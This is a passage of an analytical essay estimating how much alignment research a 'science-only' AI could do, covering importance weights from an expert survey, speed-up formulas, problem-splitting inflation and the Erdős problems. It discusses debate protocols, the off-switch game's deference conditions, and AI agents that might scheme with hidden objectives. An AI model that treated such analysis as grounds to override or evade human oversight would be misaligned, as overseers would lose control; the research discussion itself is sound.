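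If Irving and Askell are right, published work understates how much alignment research needs people. An agenda such as debate might have produced six papers in a year, most of them about algorithms and models, even though its success still depends on an open question about human judges. A science-only AI could write more papers about algorithms and models without helping to answer that question. The shares in this survey describe the research that people chose to do in 2025, and the mix needed to finish alignment research could include a good deal more work with human subjects.

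## Weighting problems by importance

A plain count gives a minor lemma the same weight as a central problem. Suppose a list has four small questions about regret bounds, all formalizable, and one question that isn't, about how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. The formalizable share is 80%, but that is a poor estimate of how much of the important work a science-only AI could do.

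The obvious repair is to give each problem a weight *w* for how much it matters. With a label *x* of 1 for a problem that passes and 0 for one that fails,

weighted share = Σ*wx* / Σ*w*.

In an invented example, four of ten problems are formalizable, so the unweighted share is 40%. If each of the other six matters three times as much as a formalizable one, the weighted share is 4/(4 + 18), or 18%. If each formalizable problem instead matters three times as much as one of the others, the weighted share is 12/(12 + 6), or 67%.

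A precise weight for every problem isn't necessary. Dividing the total weight of the problems that pass by the total weight of those that fail gives

share / (1 − share) = (number that pass / number that fail) × ρ,

where ρ is the average weight of a passing problem divided by the average weight of a failing one. In the example, (4/6) × (1/3) = 2/9, which again means a share of 2/11, or 18%. Weights can vary enormously without moving the share, as long as the problems that pass are about as important on average as the ones that fail. So the thing to find out is whether formalizable problems tend to matter more or less than the rest.

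### What the weights measure

Weights could come from expert ratings, staff numbers, funding or how much risk a solution would remove. Expert ratings are opinions that depend on how the question is worded. Staff numbers reflect salaries and fashion as well as importance. They also give a neglected problem almost no weight, even if it is neglected only because it is hard. Arb's staff estimates, for instance, put theory at 2% of the field's labour.

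Weighting by funding has the same weakness, and it also makes theory look less important than it is, because experiments on large models need expensive computing while proofs mostly need salaries. The money is also hard to divide among problems. In 2025, for example, the funder Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas and planned to spend a combined $40 million on them.

The risk a solution removes is closest to what people mean by importance, but nobody can observe it, and it depends on which other problems are already solved. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster if its objective is wrong or training fails to instil that objective, and each fault independently has a 50% chance of occurring. The risk of disaster is then 75%. Solving either problem first removes 25 percentage points of risk, and solving the other afterwards removes the remaining 50. Averaging over both orders gives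 each problem 37.5 points, and these add up to 75. With ten problems there are over 3.6 million orders, and the probabilities would be guesses.

### A survey of experts

Expert ratings are therefore the most practical source of importance weights, and the most detailed set comes from *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They wanted to tell funders which technical research on AI reliability and security would reduce risk most. They started largely from the list by Anwar and colleagues and revised it with about 15 experts, ending up with 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area.

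Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra, targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, which left 76.

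The table gives the top five areas and the six from the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety.

| Rank of 76 | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of new capabilities with scale | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
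| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
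| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 10 |
| 72 | Control theory | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 11 |

The four areas in theory of deep learning ranked even lower, at 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th, and work on the computational limits of transformers ranked 70th. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts preferred practical evaluation to theory. Nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms.

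For the science-only proposal, though, areas should be ranked by importance, not promise. Promise also depends on tractability, which here means what today's researchers could do with $10 million in two years, and a science-only AI is supposed to change that. Formal verification ranks 54th of the 76 areas by promise because its tractability is 3.09, against an average of 3.53. Its importance is average, at 3.82. Ranked by importance alone, formal verification rises to 43rd and verifiable architectures to 41st. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, barely changes rank.

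None of these ranks is precise. The top area's perfect score for importance comes from three people. Verifiable architectures had 12 ratings but the widest disagreement of any area, with a variance of 2.63 for importance. The standard error is about 0.5, so the data can't separate it from areas ranked well above or below it. The respondents also chose what to rate, and many were probably rating their own field, though nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. That would tend to raise the scores for theory, which makes its low position more convincing.

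The survey leaves out many people who might have ranked the areas differently. O'Brien and colleagues didn't survey the general public, and they restricted the list to technical work, which excluded governance and the study of AI's social effects. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one had a primary affiliation with government. The team contacted specialists in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, but too few rated those areas, so all 20 areas dropped out of the results. Most of them would probably fail the test for formalizability because they depend on human data or value judgments, so their absence makes the formalizable share look higher. The results also omit all four areas on systems other than language models, including safe reinforcement learning, and some of those would probably pass.

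### From ratings to weights

Turning the ratings into weights requires a further assumption. The six areas on theoretical foundations, the four on deep learning and the one on transformers can be treated as a rough group of mathematical areas. This grouping is new and differs from the strict count, because verifying a system requires someone to choose a specification. The group's share of the 76 areas depends heavily on the assumption used to weight them.

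| Weight given to each area | Share of the 11 mathematical areas |
|---|---|
| Equal | 14% |
| Average importance, from 1 to 5 | 11% |
| Promise | 10% |
| Importance, with each extra point multiplying the weight by ten | 2% |
| 1 if average importance is at least 4, otherwise 0 | 0% |

Using the ratings directly barely changes the share, because a scale from 1 to 5 can't represent large differences. The ratings record how strongly respondents agree that solving a problem would significantly reduce risk, so a problem rated 5 could matter far more than five times as much as one rated 1. The harm threshold compresses the differences further, since preventing a $10 billion accident and preventing human extinction could both earn a 5. If each point on the scale stands for a tenfold difference in risk, the mathematical areas make up almost none of the weighted total. The survey doesn't show which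 conversion is right. About a dozen of the 76 areas concern computer and hardware security rather than alignment, and leaving them out raises the first three shares by around two percentage points each.

The broad count also includes agendas outside mathematics, but the research areas closest to those don't score much higher for importance. Feature and circuit analysis, which resembles reverse engineering, scored 3.43, and developmental interpretability, which overlaps with learning dynamics, scored 3.75. The main exception may be research on interactions among several AI agents. All the areas in that category ranked in the top 30, and some of the work is game theory that needs no information about people.

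Asking survey respondents for ratios would help more than surveying more people. Respondents could estimate how many times as much risk solving one problem would remove as solving another, assuming the rest of the field stays as it is now.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ranking for alignment research since, but three newer documents cover related topics. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants scored the importance of areas in AI security, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance and was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. This is a smaller version of the pattern in the 2025 survey, where experts thought verification was important but difficult. The report discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products fit the recommendation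 on verification, although the experts' scores determined the ranking.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the severity of risks and who should deal with them. It didn't cover research, so using its ratings as weights would first require deciding how much solving each research problem would reduce each risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects proposals on which many researchers agree. This agreement helps in choosing which topics to include, but doesn't establish how much weight each should get.

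### Speeding up part of the work

Importance weights are suitable for estimating how much risk a science-only AI could help remove, but the speed-up formula should use shares of working time instead.

Suppose a science-only AI works on a share *s* of the total time and does that part *k* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *s*, and the accelerated part takes *s*/*k*, so the whole goes faster by a factor of

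1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*].

With *s* = 0.4, doubling the speed of the formalizable part makes the whole 1.25 times as fast. A tenfold increase gives 1.56, and unlimited speed gives only 1.67. The limits used earlier come from the same formula with *k* unlimited.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this reasoning to Gene Amdahl's 1967 work on parallel computing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes them 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the paper adds that real workflows aren't serial.

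That caveat could matter a lot for alignment. A project might need four months of proofs and six months of experiments on people. If the proofs have to come first, instant proofs cut the project from ten months to six, which is the 1.67-fold speedup in the formula. If two teams do the proofs and experiments at the same time, the project takes six months with or without instant proofs. But if many experimental teams are waiting for one theorem, proving it could save far more time than its share of the labour suggests.

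Formal steps may also be mixed in with steps that need people. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't. This would probably affect a science-only AI more than an ordinary one, because someone would have to remove information about people from each question before giving it to the AI. If that preparation took a tenth of the original working time, the limit for *s* = 0.4 would fall from 1.67 to 1/0.7, or 1.43.

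The gain also depends on what other AI systems are doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) points out that each further step in automating AI research yields a greater speed-up than the last. Instantly doing the work that takes up 16% of staff time in the broad count would, by itself, speed research up by 19%. If other systems were already doing a different half of the work instantly, adding this 16% would raise the speed-up from 2 to 1/0.34, or 2.94, an extra 47%. The extra gain would be smaller if the two shares overlapped, and the overlap could be large because general-purpose models also prove theorems.

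The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl that people with faster tools may take on bigger problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example. In April 2026, its Claude model made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of software errors. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened otherwise. A science-only AI could likewise prove thousands of theorems that nobody would have attempted, but this would bring alignment closer only if some of them turned out to matter.

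### When every problem must be solved

Using a share of problems as a measure, weighted or not, assumes that partial success has partial value. In the extreme case, where an AI system is safe only if all ten problems on a list are solved, solving nine has no value because the system is still unsafe.

If each of the ten problems independently has a 90% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A science-only AI that was certain to solve four of them would raise this to 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each problem had only a 50% chance, the same help would raise the chance of solving them all from 0.1% to 1.6%. The value of solving the formalizable problems therefore depends on the chance of solving the rest, and is small in absolute terms when that chance is very low.

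Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate how much of a job AI can do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that measures which add up separate tasks are misleading when the tasks depend on one another, and that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. That extra time would help here. If researchers freed from the four formalizable problems raised the chance of solving each of the other six from 90% to 95%, the chance of solving everything would rise from 53% to 74%. This could be optimistic, because theorists may not be good at running experiments with people.

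In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones makes a similar argument about growth. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and he expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links like this one are automated.

It is disputed whether every alignment problem has to be solved. Developers eventually need a single judgment about whether a system is safe, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls an overall safety assessment, and one badly understood part could undermine it. But many research agendas are alternatives to each other. Debate and recursive reward modelling, for example, are both meant to help people supervise systems on difficult work, and success with either might be enough. If two independent approaches each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. Real lists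 of alignment problems contain both essential problems and alternatives, and seldom label them. Treating every problem as essential is too pessimistic, but adding up their weights is probably too optimistic.

### Can formal results shrink the rest?

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the list of problems isn't fixed. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, makes this objection to Jones's model, which assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. A formal result might likewise shrink a problem that needs people, or make solving it unnecessary. A general impact measure would do this for side effects. A negative result could also help, since a proof that no training can make a model resist every prompt would let researchers stop trying and instead restrict what the model can access.

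Let *r* be the fraction of the remaining work that formal results make unnecessary. With unlimited speed on the formalizable part, the limit becomes

1 / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)].

For *s* = 0.4, removing half of the remaining work doubles the limit on the speed-up, from 1.67 to 3.33. A tenfold speed-up would require removing 83% of the remaining work, or 88% if *s* is the 16% from the survey of agendas. So the reply can save the science-only proposal only if formal results replace a great deal of other work. The fraction removed can also be negative, because theorems about transformers can add work when they have to be tested on real language models.

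The most direct evidence would be past cases in which a proof let researchers drop experiments or human judgments they had relied on, with an estimate of the time saved. Results that led only to more theorems would also have to count, so a single famous success wouldn't be enough. Researchers could also ask people working on problems that fail the test which theorem, if true, would let them stop or halve their work. The answers would show whether such theorems are conceivable, though not whether they are provable. A prediction made before an experiment would be more convincing. For example, a theorem about debate might imply that judges need to check only a tenth of the steps in an argument, and an experiment could then test whether people who checked that tenth reached equally good verdicts. Until such evidence exists, it seems safest to report the speed-up with *r* = 0 and show separately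 how other values would change it.

### Reporting a range

No source of weights is clearly right, so a single weighted share would overstate what is known. A better approach is to fix the labels, choose several weightings before calculating anything, and publish all the results. The coding is also uncertain, so the next table varies both the coding and the weights. Its rows are three codings of Arb's 74 agendas, and its columns are values of ρ, the relative importance of the agendas that pass.

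| Agendas that pass | ρ = 1/7 | ρ = 3/4 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, excluding work on neural networks in general | 1% | 7% | 9% | 24% |
| 13, the broad count | 3% | 14% | 18% | 39% |
| 26, ignoring training text | 7% | 29% | 35% | 62% |

The values 3/4 and 1/7 come from the expert survey. The 11 mathematical areas had an average importance of 2.97 and the other 65 had 3.97, a ratio of about 3/4. If each additional point means ten times the importance, the ratio becomes about 1/7. The expert survey rated its own areas, not Arb's agendas, so these ratios are only a rough guide. The value 3 represents the view that the field neglects its most important theoretical questions. Someone who cares only about worst-case agendas already holds a similar view, since 43% of those agendas in Arb's survey pass.

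In the middle row, 18% of agendas pass, with a range of 3% to 39% across the weightings tried. The range shows how much the result changes when people disagree about importance, even if they agree on every label. It isn't a confidence interval, and its ends aren't equally likely.

Reporting the value of ρ at which the conclusion would change is also useful. For the formalizable agendas to make up half of the total importance, ρ would have to be 61/13, or about 4.7, under the broad count, but only 48/26, or about 1.8, if training text doesn't count against an agenda. Someone who finds it hard to believe that the average formalizable agenda matters nearly five times as much as the average of the rest can reject a share of one half under the broad count without choosing exact weights. That share is harder to reject if training text is ignored, because a ratio of 1.8 isn't implausible and the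 ratings from 53 experts are too coarse to rule it out.

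## Avoiding a count inflated by easy subproblems

Labels and weights apply to a list of problems that is already fixed. Whoever writes the list can change the formalizable share by dividing one problem into several, so the result can mislead even if every label is correct.

Suppose the only problem on a list is how people can supervise an AI system whose research reports are too long for anyone to read in full. The answer depends on what human readers notice, so the problem doesn't count as formalizable, and the formalizable share is 0 of 1. A researcher then splits the problem into ten questions.

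| | Question | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a given fraction of passages contain an error, how many random passages must a checker read to have a 95% chance of finding one? | Passes |
| 2 | How many if the checker misses some of the errors? | Passes |
| 3 | How many if errors come in clusters? | Passes |
| 4 | How many if the AI system knows the sampling rule and tries to avoid it? | Passes |
| 5 | What is the cheapest sampling rule if some passages take longer to check? | Passes |
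| 6 | How should one combine the verdicts of checkers who err independently? | Passes |
| 7 | How should one combine them if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes? | Passes |
| 8 | How often do people miss the errors that AI systems make? | Fails (human subjects) |
| 9 | How often do different people miss the same errors? | Fails (human subjects) |
| 10 | Which errors are serious enough to matter? | Fails (value judgment) |

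The share is now 7 of 10, although nobody has made progress on the parent problem that the researcher split. Someone who answered all seven mathematical questions still wouldn't know whether people can supervise the system. If 1% of passages contain an error and the checker never misses one, the checker must read 299 passages to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which 1 − 0.99ⁿ is at least 0.95. A checker who misses half the errors must read 598, and one who misses nine in ten must read 2,995. Choosing between these figures requires an answer to question 8, which mathematics can't provide.

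### Moving the human part into an assumption

Researchers rarely split problems so crudely in published work. More often, they describe a person as a mathematical object and prove something about that object. Whether the theorem passes can then depend on its wording. A theorem about people who always choose the better option fails because it rests on a claim about people, but it passes, with the same proof, if it is reworded to be about any program that always chooses the better option. Whether people resemble such programs is then a separate question, which may never be added to the list. Supplying the objective in the codings of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" similarly removed the human part of three problems without solving it.

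The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a small assistance game about when a robot should let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows *U* and chooses rationally, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and

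E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do on its own. So the robot never loses by leaving the decision to the person, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

The human part is the assumption that the person knows *U* and acts on it. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. In an invented case, the action is worth +10 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. Waiting is then worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so waiting is better only if *e* < 1 − *p*. The robot should therefore defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90% sure of its plan will wait for a person who errs 5% of the time, but one that is 99% sure won't.

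Impact measures allow an even shorter proof. Suppose an agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes *R*(*a*) − λ*d*(*a*), where the reward *R* is between 0 and 1, *d* measures impact and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, *d* is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Doing nothing has no impact, so it scores at least 0. The chosen action scores at least as high, so its impact can't exceed 1/λ.

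This limits *d*, but people want to limit harm. That requires a constant *c* such that harm is at most *c* × *d*(*a*) for every possible action, which would limit harm to *c*/λ. The whole human part of the problem is in that first inequality, because people decide what counts as harm. In the 2016 blackout example, if *d* is the change in empowerment, the button that causes the blackout adds only one bit, so *c* would have to be enormous. Developers would then need an enormous λ to keep *c*/λ small, and the agent might do nothing useful.

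Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 prover-estimator debate addresses a known weakness of debate between AI systems: a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that is too hard for an honest opponent to find. In this protocol, one system (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then dispute the estimates, and the process continues with smaller claims until a judge can decide. The estimator only has to avoid being too confident, which it can do without finding the flaw. The main theorem is that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

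The theorem needs an assumption about the judge as well as stability, which is an assumption about arguments. The proof treats the judge's answers to the smallest claims as the standard of truth. If real people get some of those claims wrong, good average accuracy may not be enough. A judge who is right about 99% of small claims will be wrong about five on average in an argument with 500 of them, and a debater who can choose which claim to contest may steer the debate to one of those errors. Africa mentions a related problem in Google DeepMind's work on debate, where members of a jury turned out to be too correlated. He gives this problem, which is question 9 in the invented list, as an example of an obstacle that was hard to anticipate.

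The best defence of such theorems is that they replace a vague worry with a testable assumption. Before the off-switch analysis, a researcher might have asked whether people are good at supervising robots. Now they can measure whether people's error rate is lower than the robot's. A theorem about an arbitrary program also applies to more than one kind of overseer, which is why Kumar and Garrabrant expected some results from human-modelling research to still hold after a switch to algorithmic feedback. Finally, an assumption is easier to attack once it is stated. For example, the blackout could serve as a counterexample only after someone had proposed empowerment as a measure.

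This defence is convincing when the assumption is easier to establish than the parent problem was to solve. For impact measures the assumption mostly isn't easier, because finding a *d* that is large whenever people would object is nearly the original problem. The defence works better for the off-switch result, which identifies the robot's confidence as the thing to watch. But that result also implies that deference breaks down when the robot knows much more than the person, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most. Debate seems to be in between, since experimenters can measure errors on small claims but would have to look for the worst cases as well as the average. In all three cases it is reasonable to credit the theorem as progress, but not to count the parent problem as formalizable.

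### Problems that are easy to state

Splitting a problem that is already on a list changes how many entries it has. Other problems are never listed because nobody has stated them well enough.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, filters safety problems differently, by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. He calls a problem legible if they can, so that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI system while it remained visibly unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy without noticing them. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, because solving them removes a reason to delay deployment even though illegible problems remain.

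Readers disagreed about how this works in practice. One objected that neither the post nor the discussion had given a concrete example, and another was more worried about society's filters for what counts as a "real problem". A third found the post close to their own thinking but didn't expect progress on legible problems to give people much unfounded confidence. The argument also depends on leaders holding back a system with a visible unsolved problem, but they might deploy it anyway under competitive pressure.

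A problem can be "legible" in this sense without being formalizable. A minister can easily see why an AI system shouldn't help people make biological weapons, but deciding which help is unacceptable requires a value judgment. Decision theory is much closer to mathematics, but few ministers could say why it matters for safety. Dai's argument therefore doesn't establish that lists contain too much formal work, but it is a reason to ask why some problems get written down and others don't. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples. He describes many of the problems as philosophical and doubts that he could make all of them clear to the relevant people. Problems like these are likely to be missing from a list of research projects, and few of them have formal statements.

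Selection and splitting have the same effect on the arithmetic. Let σ be how many times as likely a passing problem is to reach the list as a failing one. Let *m* and *n* be the average number of entries that each passing and each failing problem becomes. Then

(entries that pass / entries that fail) = (problems that pass / problems that fail) × σ × *m*/*n*.

Suppose a fifth of all alignment problems are formalizable, and that these are twice as likely as the others to reach the list and are split into one and a half times as many subproblems. The ratio of formalizable to non-formalizable items then rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the observed share from 20% to 43%. The same formula can estimate the underlying share from an observed one. Arb's team admits to favouring legible work. If σ × *m*/*n* were 2 for its survey, the 18% of agendas in the broad count would correspond to about 10% of the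 underlying problems.

Nobody has measured σ, *m* or *n* for alignment research, and a count could also understate the formalizable share. Arb's survey divides tests of models into 12 agendas, largely by what is being tested, which makes that share look smaller. Splitting therefore doesn't always favour mathematics, although one would most expect it to in a list by mathematicians.

### What happened with the Erdős problems

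Pure mathematics is a useful comparison because every problem can be formalized, so the only question is how to count them. Paul Erdős posed problems throughout his career, some trivial and others central to a field. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by September 2026 had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems.

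AI systems solved the obscure problems first. Feng and colleagues (2026) used a system built on Google's Gemini to examine 700 problems that the site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. They concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard. Other early claims of AI solutions also turned out to have precedents. On Christmas morning in 2025, two enthusiasts announced an AI solution to problem 333, but Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

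In January 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel the solution was. Solutions that AI systems found alone were short and mostly followed a standard technique. The more difficult papers were mainly human work, with AI helping on code, calculations or references. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that he attributes this partly to a selection effect. Autonomous systems can try hundreds of problems cheaply, so they do well on the many neglected ones, a lot of which have simple solutions. Tao also warned that people seldom report failures, so the reported successes are weak evidence of the success rate. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research institute, that the open problems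 AI had solved by then were about as hard as a mid-tier or low-tier Olympiad problem.

One of the best-known results also involved splitting. In May 2026 a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The 353 were formal statements in Lean, a proof assistant, and some problems had separate statements for different parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. The site now marks a fifth as solved, although the result depends on what "density" means in the question. Of the two that remain open, the agent had settled two of three parts of one and only a variant of the other. The announced count was therefore about twice the number of problems clearly resolved.

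Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark partly to avoid such difficulties. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures he thought were especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the best model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two conjectures and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved five in total, which cost more than $220,000 in computing.

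Two out of 68 is 2.9%, and nine out of 353 is 2.5%. These similar percentages don't show that the systems did about equally well, because the earlier set was whatever volunteers had happened to formalize, while Bloom included a problem only if a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Comparing percentages across two lists of alignment problems would be just as misleading if one contained lemmas and the other whole research programmes.

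Even the careful benchmark splits two problems, so its 68 conjectures cover only 65. A problem about bipartite graphs counts twice because it has two parts, and one about colouring the plane counts three times. The colouring problem is to find the fewest colours needed so that no two points a unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is 6 would disprove the other two, so one theorem would settle three entries, which is more than Astra's total score on the benchmark.

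Easy problems were solved first, but hard ones followed within the year, so the early pattern doesn't show what AI can't do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean certified both the statement and the proof. A count taken partway through a period like this reflects which problems people had tried as much as what the systems could do.

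Famous problems can also inflate a count in a subtler way. Liu asks mathematicians not to present solving an easier or duller version of a well-known conjecture as a breakthrough on the original. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also refutes it in every higher dimension, but experts mostly care about two dimensions, where it is still open. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allowed an external force that the prize problem doesn't. By late November there was a claimed proof without the force, but nobody had independently checked it.

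So a solution to a variant can come shortly before a solution to the original problem. But in mathematics, whatever a partial result leaves open is more mathematics, and a stronger prover may finish it. An alignment theorem often leaves open a question about people. A science-only AI could prove theorems about checkers for years without getting any closer to knowing how often human readers miss an error.

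Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that solving as many problems as possible is a poor goal even for mathematicians. Solving problems used to go along with other aims, such as developing theories and training students, so it was a fair proxy for them. He expects it to stop tracking those aims once people optimize it too hard, and he thinks AI makes this more likely because it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. The share of alignment problems that can be formalized could become a poor measure in the same way. If funders used it to decide whether to build a science-only AI, supporters would have a reason to split problems until the share looked high.

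### Safeguards

Five rules, applied in order, remove most of the inflation.

1. Fix the decomposition before anyone codes it. If one question's answer immediately gives another's, merge them. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their set in advance and chose problems so that solving one wouldn't immediately yield another, apart from the three colouring conjectures.
2. For each part that passes, ask whether solving it would close the parent. If it would do so only under an assumption about people, write the assumption down. When one of Erdős's questions had several versions, Bloom kept the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.
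3. Record what remains, specifically enough for someone to test it. "People must be good judges" is too vague. "People must miss fewer than half of the errors in reports of this kind" would do.
4. Keep the parent's original weight and share it among the parts, so that splitting a problem doesn't make it more important.
5. Have a critic of the agenda do the split. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of his site's problems as a benchmark for AI, which made him a good person to choose the 68.

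The fourth rule is weaker than it looks, because a parent problem with mostly mathematical parts still appears mostly formalizable if the parts get equal weights. An estimate of the speed-up should weight the parts by working time, as before. An estimate of how many problems a science-only AI could solve by itself should count the parent only if solving the parts that pass would be enough to solve it.

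Critics can also bias a split. In the invented example, a critic could ask question 8 separately for ten kinds of report, which would add nine failing entries. A supporter of the agenda should therefore review the critic's version, and if the two can't agree, both versions should appear with the result.

The next table applies the rules to the problem of supervising long reports, first on its own and then in a list with nine other problems, two of which pass. Question 1 is a special case of question 2 in which the checker misses nothing. Question 6 is a special case of question 7 in which the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Merging each pair leaves eight questions, of which five pass. The critic estimates that those five would take a tenth of the total work, because the mathematics is mostly standard and experiments on readers are slow.

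| Treatment of the supervision problem | Share when it is the only problem | Share on the list of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | 0% | 20% |
| Ten questions, each counted as a problem | 70% | 47% |
| Eight questions after merging, each counted as a problem | 63% | 41% |
| One problem's weight, shared equally among the eight | 63% | 26% |
| One problem's weight, shared by the critic's estimate of the work | 10% | 21% |
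| Credit only if the passing questions would close the parent | 0% | 20% |

On the list of ten, the careless split more than doubles the share, and keeping the parent's original weight removes most of the increase. When the problem stands alone, dividing its weight equally among the subproblems does not lower the share, and only the critic's estimate or the test of closing the parent does. A fair report for the longer list would give a share of 20% by problems closed and 21% by work, and would list the three remaining questions about readers.

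## Checking the labels against what AI systems have done

The experiments below can test whether the label "formalizable" predicts which kinds of research AI systems do well. If it does, the shares in the earlier sections also roughly forecast how much alignment research AI could take over. Otherwise, a share of 18% shouldn't be taken to mean that AI can do 18% of the work. The experiments don't show what a science-only AI could do, because all the systems in them learned from human text.

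So far the label looks like a poor predictor of what AI systems have done. Whether somebody has set a measurable target seems to matter more than whether the work involves people.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The main alternative predictor is whether a task is crisp or fuzzy, a distinction that the UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks have no agreed test, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how. The institute worries about fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what a body of research implies about a future system.

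The institute's researchers consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents works out how to align the next. At every step, people need a well-calibrated probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Estimating that probability involves at least two fuzzy tasks, even if the individual experiments look crisp.

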